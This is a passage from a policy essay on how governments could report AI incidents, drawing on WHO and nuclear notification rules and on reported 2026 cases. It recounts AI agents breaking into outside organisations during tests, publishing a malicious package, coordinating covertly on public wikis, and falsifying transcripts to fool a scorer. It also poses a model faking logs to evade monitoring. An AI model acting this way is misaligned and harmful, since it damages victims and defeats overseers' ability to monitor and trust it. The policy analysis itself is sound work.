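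OpenAI and Hugging Face both wanted to find the answer and were free to talk. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hugging Face would then have had to prove its case, and OpenAI could have denied it. If the victim had been a Chinese port, half the evidence would have been in Beijing and half in San Francisco, and each government would have had reasons to withhold its half.

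Outsiders who want proof also have to trust the developer's records. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine its agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The falsification was small in scale and, in the cases the investigators saw, was aimed at an automated scorer, not people. But agents can alter the records of their own behaviour, which an air filter cannot do, so a foreign government that received such transcripts as proof of an accident would have a fair reason to doubt them.

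### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

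These organisations had been affected. In one incident the model obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Within about an hour 15 systems ran it, including one at a security company whose business includes scanning such packages. PyPI's security systems then detected the malware and removed it automatically, but nobody outside Anthropic is known to have connected it to an AI developer.

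Meta's case became public when The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). The confirmation came on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta attributed the incident to an error by Irregular, an outside company that tests models.

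Google stayed silent for longer, between seven and eleven weeks depending on when in July it found out. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May and that Google knew by July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the newspaper asked about them. It said it had not thought public disclosure was warranted, because the models did no harm and withdrew as soon as they recognised a real company.

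Irregular was also running the Google tests, the Anthropic tests and some of OpenAI's. A testing contractor with four of the largest developers as clients may know more about the industry's accidents than any government does, at least until a developer discovers a break-in itself. But the contractor is bound to its clients by contract, and a rival state can't call it for information.

### Attacks that looked like spam

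On 24 May AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers. A moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the posts as spam. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents went on to make about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Nobody publicly connected the agents with OpenAI until 4 September, when four volunteer researchers published their findings.

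The researchers found the site without a tip. After the Hugging Face attack, they went looking for AI agents on the open internet and used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to suggest kinds of old website where agents might be able to write. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reported that about 98.5 percent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily. Many other companies use it too, so this is good supporting evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but not proof. Reuters had firmer confirmation from two people familiar with the matter, who also said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied a related claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

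RubyGems, a registry of shared code for the Ruby programming language, had a similar experience in May. It noticed an attack immediately and temporarily stopped accepting new accounts. A board member of the organisation behind RubyGems called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026), while a security specialist thought his company, Mend.io, was the main target. The headline of Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* presents staff as the target. About four months later, three of the four DseWiki researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents.

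Spam is so common that administrators have little reason to ask who sent it. They delete it, which may destroy the evidence. Doctors give an unexplained pneumonia more attention than moderators give an unexplained batch of junk files.

The UK government's AI Security Institute was responsible for an incident from 25 to 28 July, when agents it was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an outsider publicly warned that code submitted by an agent contained malware. The agents' attempts failed. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) by Anthropic, whose model was the main one involved.

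### Days from event to disclosure

The table counts days from the start of each incident. If a developer gave only a month, the range covers every possible starting day. A dash marks an interval that lacks exact dates.

| Incident | Began | Noticed after | Attributed after | Public after | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal server (contained) | 26 June | 1 day, by OpenAI | 1 day | 40 days | OpenAI |
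| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 2–4 days, by the victim | 9 days | 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April for the earliest | 85–114 days, by Anthropic | Same time | 91–120 days | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | 31–91 days, by Google | Same time | 110–140 days | Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| One company (Meta) | — | — | — | — | The Information, then Meta |
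| DseWiki (OpenAI) | 24 May | 9 days, as spam | 103 days or less | 103 days | Volunteer researchers |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | At once, as spam | About 120 days | About 120 days | Volunteer researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 July | Within days, as malware | — | 10 days | The institute |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | — | — | — | — | Australia's government |

For DseWiki, the attribution date is when the researchers published, although OpenAI knew earlier. For the Anthropic and Google cases, the date of noticing is when the developer noticed. The victims in the Anthropic case had not seen the break-in, so they could not have attributed it.

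Hugging Face's case was among the fastest to become public, and it is the only one in which the victim raised the alarm and the developer then came forward. It is also the best known, so anyone who judges AI incidents by it will overestimate how quickly they become public. Four of the others took at least three months. The median natural outbreak that Kluberg and colleagues studied took 32 days. The comparison is not strict, because their study covers hundreds of outbreaks, while the AI incidents are a handful of cases that journalists and researchers happened to find.

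The list probably has gaps too. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found traces of OpenAI's agents only when it looked for them after the DseWiki report, and confirmed them in early October, almost five months after the first edits. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outsiders had traced agents to twelve more websites, with activity both before and after the period the original researchers had covered. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers were still finding new sites on 10 September.

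Every model in the table comes from an American developer. Chinese developers may have had no such incidents, or outsiders may not have heard about them. American companies face an aggressive technology press, and their employees talk to reporters. For example, Reuters' account of the DseWiki affair drew on four people familiar with resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation. Beijing can learn a lot about American incidents from the news, but Washington would have to work much harder to learn about Chinese ones. As a result, p is probably lower for the Chinese government than for the American one.

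### Spies and resident evaluators

AI projects may still be more visible than press reports and security logs suggest. Both governments have strong reasons to spy on each other's developers, and company networks are less protected than missile silos. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The company told its staff but not the public, which learned of it more than a year later. A foreign intelligence service with the same access in June 2026 might have read about the compromised server on the same day as OpenAI's responders. Some developers also let outside evaluators work on their premises, and an evaluator may notice something the company has overlooked.

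If this is right, contained incidents are less hidden than they look, and governments that expect to be found out should report more of them. But the formula depends on the hiding government's own estimate of p, and a spy it doesn't know about doesn't change that estimate. A general suspicion that the rival is listening would raise it, but by less than a monitoring station that everyone can see.

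A state that learns something by spying may also prefer to keep quiet, because disclosure can expose its source. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, Moscow at first said that the plane had flown on. Five days later the American ambassador played the UN Security Council recordings of the Soviet pilots made by a Japanese listening station, and Moscow admitted the shooting. Japanese officials had been reluctant to release the recordings, and Soviet forces reportedly changed their radio frequencies afterwards. The deaths of 269 people justified that loss of intelligence, but an AI agent that ran out of control on a developer's network and hurt nobody would hardly do so.

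This kind of silence is also dangerous. Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese developer has lost control of an agent with strong hacking skills. Officials in Washington would be alarmed, but they couldn't tell from fragments of intercepted messages whether it was an accident or a weapons test, and they couldn't ask without revealing that they were listening.

A right to ask questions, like the one in the 1971 American–Soviet agreement, would partly solve this. When the WHO questions a government, it may keep its source confidential if it can justify doing so. Washington could likewise ask Beijing a general question about unusual activity without saying why. But a question that is too specific would reveal the source, and the Chinese government could answer that nothing had happened.

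Evaluators are limited in a different way, because they work on the developer's terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, with most of the focus on the last week. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their text indicated. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the contained incidents got the least outside scrutiny. OpenAI invited them after its public disclosure. Even a permanent evaluator would answer to the company, its home government or the public, and an American evaluator who privately warned Beijing would risk prosecution.

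### What better monitoring could find

The easiest improvement would be for developers to search their own records. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its review and had identified all three incidents by the second. Neither Anthropic nor the victims it contacted had noticed them in the preceding months. It has urged other laboratories to do the same kind of review. For break-ins that victims miss, regular reviews could cut the delay from months to perhaps days, provided the developer then tells someone.

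Attribution would be quicker if victims and developers exchanged technical traces as the Ring of Five exchanges air measurements. A victim could send stolen passwords, addresses and server names to every frontier developer, and each could check them against its own logs. OpenAI might have recognised its agents several days sooner if Hugging Face had sent it such a list on 16 July. But a developer that wanted to hide an incident could falsely report no match, much as no state admitted responsibility when the IAEA asked about the ruthenium.

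METR has asked for more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, they could establish what happened in a contained incident and look for places where an agent had tampered with the record. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results.

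Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter dated 7 August that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. Unlike voluntary reviews, a legal duty to disclose would cover developers that prefer silence, but only those under American law. China would need its own rules, and neither country could check whether the other's developers were complying.

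Public databases are the weakest of the available monitors. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, is dated 4 September, the day the story appeared in the press. Its machine-written summary places the event in the spring of 2024, two years too early. A ministry could not use such a database to learn of an incident before the press reported it.

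## Deciding whether an AI event counts as an emergency

A government that learns of an AI incident has to decide whether it promised to report that kind of event. Washington and Beijing have published no test for this. Health officials have had the Annex 2 test since 2007 and often reach different answers with it, even though doctors understand outbreaks far better than anyone understands runaway AI agents.

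### How consistently officials apply the Annex 2 test

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked 193 of the national offices that report outbreaks to the WHO about ten invented events, and 142 replied. The events included an unexplained pneumonia that had killed health workers, drinking water contaminated with arsenic, a rise in dengue fever and injuries from an accidental explosion. For each event, officials answered the four questions and then said whether their country should notify the WHO. Seven outside experts did the same, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five experts gave it.

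For each of six events, between 76 and 91 percent of officials would have notified the WHO. On the other four, only 54 to 60 percent chose the more popular answer. The typical office recognised four of the five events that the experts wanted reported, but only two of the four that they thought did not need reporting. Even for a case of wild polio, which states must always report, at least 9 percent of officials did not choose to notify.

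In 64 percent of the offices, officials also broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, contradicting their own answers. They disagreed most on the question about international spread, which accounted for five of the ten most divided answers, including one about the pneumonia. They also disagreed about whether the local appearance of a bacterium that no antibiotic could kill was "unusual". Haustein and colleagues remark that one could, somewhat cynically, call growing drug resistance expected. A government could similarly argue that another break-in by an AI model is expected, because models from several developers broke into outsiders' systems during tests in 2026.

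Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, checked the test against 175 past events, such as new pathogens and new drug resistance. An investigator applied the four questions to each event using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The test would have led to reports of 44 of those 46, and also of 80 of the other 129.

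The investigator's answers matched the experts' hindsight 50 percent of the time on seriousness, 58 percent on unusualness, 81 percent on international spread, and 96 percent on travel and trade restrictions. The result on spread is compatible with the survey, because a single investigator can predict spread well even if officials in 142 countries disagree about it. Two rival governments are more like those officials than like the single investigator.

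Neither study shows that the test itself stops governments from reporting. In the survey by Haustein and colleagues, the national offices leaned towards reporting, but the paper cites a WHO audit which found that these offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues suspect political, economic and other obstacles inside countries. Officials may also have been more willing to report in a survey than they would be in a real outbreak. (The WHO funded the study and employed two of its authors.) Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, write that it remains unclear how these offices decide whether to notify the WHO.

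### Uncertain facts as a reason to wait

Uncertainty can delay a warning even when everyone agrees on what counts as an emergency. Until about mid-January 2020, Wuhan's health bulletins stated that investigators had found no clear evidence of the new pneumonia spreading between people. Such a statement can stay true for weeks if officials test few patients, and readers abroad may take it to mean that the disease doesn't spread between people.

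The WHO's own advisers had the same difficulty, though they had no motive to hide an outbreak. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, partly because the rules allowed only a yes or a no, and the committee suggested adding an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared the emergency a week later. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government that delays is stalling or sincerely wants better facts.

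With AI, officials may not even be sure that anything abnormal has happened. OpenAI's staff at first thought the June 2026 takeover of their own server was part of a test, and a government could have given the same explanation in good faith.

### Whether AI laws require harm first

Domestic AI laws already contain definitions that two governments could borrow, but most of them apply only after somebody has suffered harm. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to any of these:

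- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Gomez and colleagues read all four as requiring harm that has already happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. That exception is hard to use because a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what counts as breaching each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes somewhat further by also covering serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

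California's SB 53 has a list of four "critical safety incidents". The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
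3. The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Only the fourth trigger requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 has a second, slightly broader definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, under which interference with weights counts if it results in property damage. Gomez and colleagues quote the broader wording, but the duty to report uses the narrower one. So if a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights, the first trigger would not apply until someone was hurt. The bill was deliberately light, and a California State Assembly analysis called it much narrower than the safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

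New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the amendment replaced much of the text with language similar to California's. New York's law therefore probably requires harm in the same places as California's.

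The two states differ more clearly on how certain a developer must be before it has to report. California's duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident. In New York it can also begin when the developer learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. New York's standard would suit a channel between governments, because a government could not use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for not reporting.

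### An escalation test designed for AI

Gomez and colleagues wrote their own test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does existing law put the incident out of scope, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
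4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness shared by other developers or countries?

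Assessors "escalate" an incident straight to an international response if it meets the third criterion or causes level 4 or 5 harm that spreads across borders. They issue an "alert", which means sharing information or offering support, for near misses and less severe cross-border incidents, and "discard" the rest. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the third criterion applies before anyone confirms harm because there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole path from the risk to the damage.

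The researchers then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A China-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
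| About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
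| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-made news | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data | Escalate |

The three incidents were discarded for different reasons. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, the scope rule excluded military targeting, and AI was a possible means of detecting the school shooting but did not cause it. The ricin result is worrying for a channel between rivals. If doubt about AI's role is enough to set an incident aside, a government can avoid reporting it by not investigating the cause.

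The results for the other incidents also depended on judgement. The researchers classed the coding agent incident as an alert, even though nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, which sounds like a loss of control. They escalated the deepfake and psychological harm cases because they assessed many small harms together. But they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of their quantified scale, and that the scale has no way to combine categories.

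From this exercise and a reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four patterns that lead to under-detection:

- Rules wait for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier, as with stolen weights. The health rules avoid this for smallpox.
- Rules assess each incident alone. One fake image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions of them together reach 4 or 5.
- Some legal thresholds are too vague to test, like the EU's on fundamental rights. Others are so high that serious events fall below them. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people would not meet California's figures.
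- Rules look for events that start and stop, but some harms are continuous. For these, the researchers suggest borrowing from banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it.

The second pattern matters most for rivals. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests that involved the same contractor. Under a rule that assessed each break-in separately, they might all have counted as minor, but together they pointed to a weakness in how the industry ran its tests. The fourth pattern matters least, since a slow rise in psychological harm doesn't require notifying Beijing immediately.

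The four patterns are well-argued predictions about what the laws will miss, based on a desk exercise. The people who designed the framework also chose the incidents and judged whether each result was right. Edelstein and colleagues had separated those jobs by using experts who did not know what the investigator had decided. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently, and that ten incidents cannot represent every risk. They also compared the legal texts as they stood in April 2026, before that summer's break-ins, and did not count the real incidents that developers had failed to report.

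### Two incidents judged on the day

Hindsight makes classification look easier than it is, so it helps to try the tests using only what people knew at the time. For AI, the four health questions might become:

1. Is the actual or likely harm serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will reach other countries or happen there too?
4. Is there a significant risk that another government will mistake it for an attack or impose restrictions because of it?

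As with outbreaks, two yeses would require a report.

The first incident is the break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026 the company knew that autonomous AI agents had been inside its systems, but did not know whose they were. Its investigators could not yet have been sure how serious the damage was. The event was unusual, and developers in many countries rely on the platform, so the answer to both the second and third questions is yes. The American government should therefore have sent a report that day, although it could only have said that unidentified agents were active. On 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence, the government could have added that the incident was an American accident.

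The incident did not clearly meet any of the legal triggers, however. Even on 20 July, nobody was known to be hurt, which rules out California's first and third triggers, and there was no sign of damage on the scale of the second. For the fourth, OpenAI would have needed evidence that its agents had deceived it. Its responders found Hugging Face's passwords and keys that day, which pointed to theft rather than deception. The agents were also taking part in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether the test had invited the behaviour. Under the EU definition, a report would have required serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and neither was established.

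The second incident is invented. A developer's staff discover that a model used inside the company has spent a week writing false entries in its activity log so that a monitoring program would not stop it. The model never left the company's network, and the staff have switched it off. This is unusual, so the answer to the second question is yes. Nobody has been harmed, nothing has spread, and a rival would react only if it found out. An official who gave weight to what the model might have done next could also answer yes to the first question, but one who was reluctant to report would count only one yes and not report the incident.

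California's fourth trigger, however, fits this incident well. The model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, and it did so outside any test. Only the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is debatable.

| Test | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | Evasion inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted health questions | Report | Report | Probably no report |
| EU AI Act | No report | Probably no report | No report |
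| California's SB 53 | No known developer to report it | Doubtful | Probably report |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Alert | Escalate | Alert or escalate |

California's law is thus more likely to require a report of the contained incident than of the spillover incident that made headlines worldwide. The health questions give the opposite result because they were written with contagion in mind. If Washington and Beijing copied either model unchanged, they would leave out a kind of incident that one of them has good reason to care about.

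The last row depends on the meaning of "loss of control". At Hugging Face, nobody could tell on 16 July whether the agents had escaped or a criminal had sent them. Inside the company, staff could switch the model off as soon as they caught it, but catching it took them a week. Both governments could accept the phrase in a text and still disagree about whether it covers each of these incidents.

### Silence and false alarms

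A government that would rather not report an event benefits from any unclear wording in the definition of an emergency, because it makes the first assessment itself. It can say that AI's role is unconfirmed, then that the incident was part of a test, and then that the harm was minor. Each argument may be reasonable on its own, and the rival cannot check any of them without the developer's records.

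The health survey shows roughly how much cover this gives a government that stays silent. On the four events that the experts thought did not need reporting, between 42 and 60 percent of the officials agreed. A government that kept quiet about one of them could say that about half the world's health offices would have done the same. If it kept quiet about an event that the experts thought notifiable, most of its peers would have disagreed with that decision.

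A clearer rule changes a government's decision when the two sides of the reporting formula are nearly equal. Suppose a spillover incident has B = 2, C = 8 and a 55 percent chance that outsiders trace it. An exposed government loses 8, plus up to 4 for the concealment, and the second amount shrinks as more observers accept its excuse. If 82 percent of observers think it should have reported, it loses about 11.3 when exposed, the left side is 8.2 and it reports. If only half think so, it loses 10, the left side is 7.5 and it does not report. For a contained incident with a 10 percent chance of exposure, the left side is at most 2.2 however clear the rule is. Better definitions will therefore increase reporting of spillover incidents more than reporting of contained ones.

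Drafters could respond with a very broad trigger, but that risks too many alerts. Suppose five of every 100 AI incidents are real emergencies, and officials screen 100 incidents a year with a test that performs as the Annex 2 test did in the study by Edelstein and colleagues. The test would probably catch all five emergencies, but it would also flag about 59 other incidents, so only one alert in 13 would concern a real emergency. Officials who received such alerts every week would start to skim them. A rival might also suspect that some were meant to distract it.

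Health officials filter events before reporting them. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* found that by December 2011 the WHO had posted 24 American reports on its secure website, or about five a year. Half concerned influenza, and one concerned an oil spill. Both Haustein's and Edelstein's teams considered false positives tolerable as long as the number of reports stayed low. This is less reassuring between rivals, because every report reveals something to a competitor.

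Both false alarms and silence can damage an alert system. The WHO was criticised for causing unnecessary fear when it declared an emergency over influenza in 2009, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*. Five years later, reviewers criticised the response to Ebola as too slow and thought that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. Officials who have just been blamed for an unnecessary alarm have a personal reason to wait next time.

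### Clearer triggers

The simplest remedy is a short list of events that a government must always report, like smallpox and polio in the health rules. A list leaves less to argue about, though the answers on polio suggest that a few officials will hesitate anyway. Lists also tend to reflect the last disaster. SARS is on the health list, but COVID-19 was a new disease and had to go through the four questions. For AI, the items in Gomez and colleagues' third criterion are a sensible start, but "loss of control" needs a definition that an official can check within hours. Two possible entries, both matters of fact, are an agent that has entered a computer in the other country without permission and an agent that its operator has tried and failed to stop. Neither would cover the model that falsified its log.

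Numerical thresholds are harder to dispute once the figures are known. DORA, the EU's digital resilience rules for financial companies, uses several measures at once, including more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption of over 24 hours, effects in two or more member states and losses above €100,000. Companies must also combine incidents that share a root cause, so they can't avoid a threshold by splitting one failure into several. But Hugging Face might not have been able to count the affected customers by 16 July. Thresholds would work better for AI if they were based on something visible early, such as how many foreign networks an agent has reached or how many hours it has run since staff tried to stop it. They would still miss a single break-in at a hospital or a missile warning centre, so they should supplement the list rather than replace it.

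A severity scale is more useful for explaining an event than for triggering a warning. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, developed by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, runs from 1 to 7, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the last. Officials rate their own country's events, and early ratings can be far off. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident 4, raised it to 5 within about a week, and raised it to 7, the same as Chernobyl, only after a month. If Japan's duty to warn had depended on a high rating, the warning would have come too late. A government reporting an AI incident would be just as tempted to start low, and there are no decades of measurements to check its rating against. A scale could still give officials an option between a full alarm and silence. The WHO's committee wanted such an option in January 2020, but the 2024 amendments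 to the health rules did not add one.

A notice "for information" fills that gap with a lower C than a full alert. The sender reports an event without conceding that it is an emergency or that any duty applied. Both older systems already allow this. A party to the Early Notification Convention may report nuclear accidents outside the mandatory definition, and a state may keep the WHO advised of events it isn't required to notify. The government in the ambiguous case above had 7.5 on the left side, so it would send a notice with a C of 7. Contained incidents would still go unreported unless C fell below 2.2. A government could also misuse the notice to play down a real emergency. The two sides could limit that by agreeing that an event on the mandatory list always requires a full alert and that the recipient of any notice may ask questions.

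*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* makes a more unusual proposal, which would define incidents before any occur. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case" with evidence for claims such as that the system cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a developer had claimed that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, the falsified log would count. The proposal covers publicly released systems, although the paper notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The scheme would work poorly between rivals because each case would describe a model's abilities and safeguards in detail. Neither government would show its cases to the other, so neither could tell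 whether an event had contradicted the other side's claims. Developers who wrote vague claims would also have fewer incidents to report.

Practice would help whichever trigger the governments chose. In the health survey, agreement with the experts was higher among offices that used the Annex 2 test more often, although frequency of use and national income together explained only 15 percent of the differences in scores. American and Chinese officials could repeat the exercise by separately classifying ten invented AI incidents and comparing their answers. That would show them where they disagree about words such as "serious" and "control" without either side disclosing a real incident.

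## Military secrecy and exemptions from reporting

Even a clear rule about when to report may not cover military incidents if a government can exempt its armed forces. The nuclear treaty makes warnings about weapons accidents voluntary, while the health rules make no exception for military causes. Each approach depends on features of reactors or diseases that AI lacks.

### Why the nuclear treaty leaves out weapons

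The experts who drafted the Early Notification Convention in Vienna in 1986 argued until the last day of their meeting about whether it should cover nuclear weapons. Iran wanted the treaty to cover weapons and weapons tests explicitly. A group that included France, India and Japan proposed covering any nuclear accident, whatever the source. According to the IAEA record of the final meeting on 15 August, the American expert had instructions until the previous day to oppose any mention of weapons activities, even an implicit one, on grounds of national security. He also argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need detailed rules.

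The Dutch chairman broke the deadlock by adding one sentence, Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, which says that states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents outside the mandatory list. States could already do this without a treaty, so the article was useful mainly because it gave governments a provision under which they could promise to do so. The chairman asked the nuclear powers to confirm their policies at a special session in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), all five did, while the conference turned down proposals to make such notice compulsory.

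| Country | What it promised | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Notice of all accidents that have or might have cross-border effects | A voluntary national policy |
| Soviet Union | Notice of all nuclear accidents that threaten a cross-border release | Said it was "prepared" to do so |
| China | Notice of other accidents that might have cross-border radiological effects | Voluntary |
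| United Kingdom | Notice of accidents to military facilities or equipment with such effects | Would do so "in practice" |
| France | "Appropriate information" on accidents likely to have significant cross-border effects | May withhold information that endangers its security |

It is unclear how far these promises bind anyone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that a government's public declarations can be legally binding if it intends them to be. India took a similar view when it signed the Convention, saying that it was joining in view of the five powers' "solemn assurance" and that it gives public declarations of policy the same validity as other commitments. But a government that calls its promise voluntary can say that it never intended to be bound. In November 1986, China repeated its promise in a note from its Resident Representative to the IAEA, again calling it "voluntary".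 The American and Soviet declarations at signing did not mention weapons.

France's position was the least consistent. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987), the French minister Alain Madelin told the special session that secrecy was the worst policy and did not even work, because detection systems exposed what was hidden. Later in the speech he promised notice of other accidents under conditions France had set in August, including the right to withhold information for security reasons. At the same meeting India's delegate, Raja Ramanna, said weapons had been omitted because the defence services of certain countries opposed including them.

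The exemption covers nuclear weapons but not military reactors, because the mandatory list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located". Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the special session that accidents in military installations were to be reported too, since a neighbour faces the same hazard either way (the IAEA published a record of his speech). A navy therefore has to warn other states if one of its submarine reactors sends a dangerous plume across a border. The drafters could exempt weapons without exempting everything a military owns because a warhead and a reactor are different machines.

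As far as outsiders know, no accident with a nuclear warhead since 1986 has spread radioactivity across a border, so nobody has had to keep the five promises.

### Military events under the health rules

The International Health Regulations have no equivalent of Article 3. They define a reportable event by its danger to health, and their Article 7 requires a state to share information about an unusual event on its territory "irrespective of origin or source". The same reporting rules therefore apply to a pathogen that escapes from a military laboratory and to an outbreak that begins in a market.

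When the United States accepted the Regulations in 2006, it attached an understanding about its armed forces. The understanding applies only to Article 9, under which a state reports health risks outside its own territory as far as practicable, though people sometimes take it for a general military exemption. The United States said that a notification would not be practicable if it undermined the ability of American forces to operate effectively, so an outbreak among American troops abroad might go unreported. The understanding does not excuse the country from reporting an accident at a military laboratory in Maryland, and in a separate understanding it said that states must report accidental and deliberate releases as well as natural ones.

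### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology plant in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Residents began to fall ill within days, and at least 66 died over the following weeks. Local authorities vaccinated tens of thousands of people and told the public that the cause was infected meat.

The Soviet government told no other government about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Émigré publications in West Germany reported an epidemic later that year. When the United States raised the matter in March 1980, the Soviet government repeated its explanation that contaminated meat was the cause. This was plausible because livestock south of the city had died of anthrax. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the city's military plant, but several independent Western scientists found the Soviet account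 credible, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to defend it.

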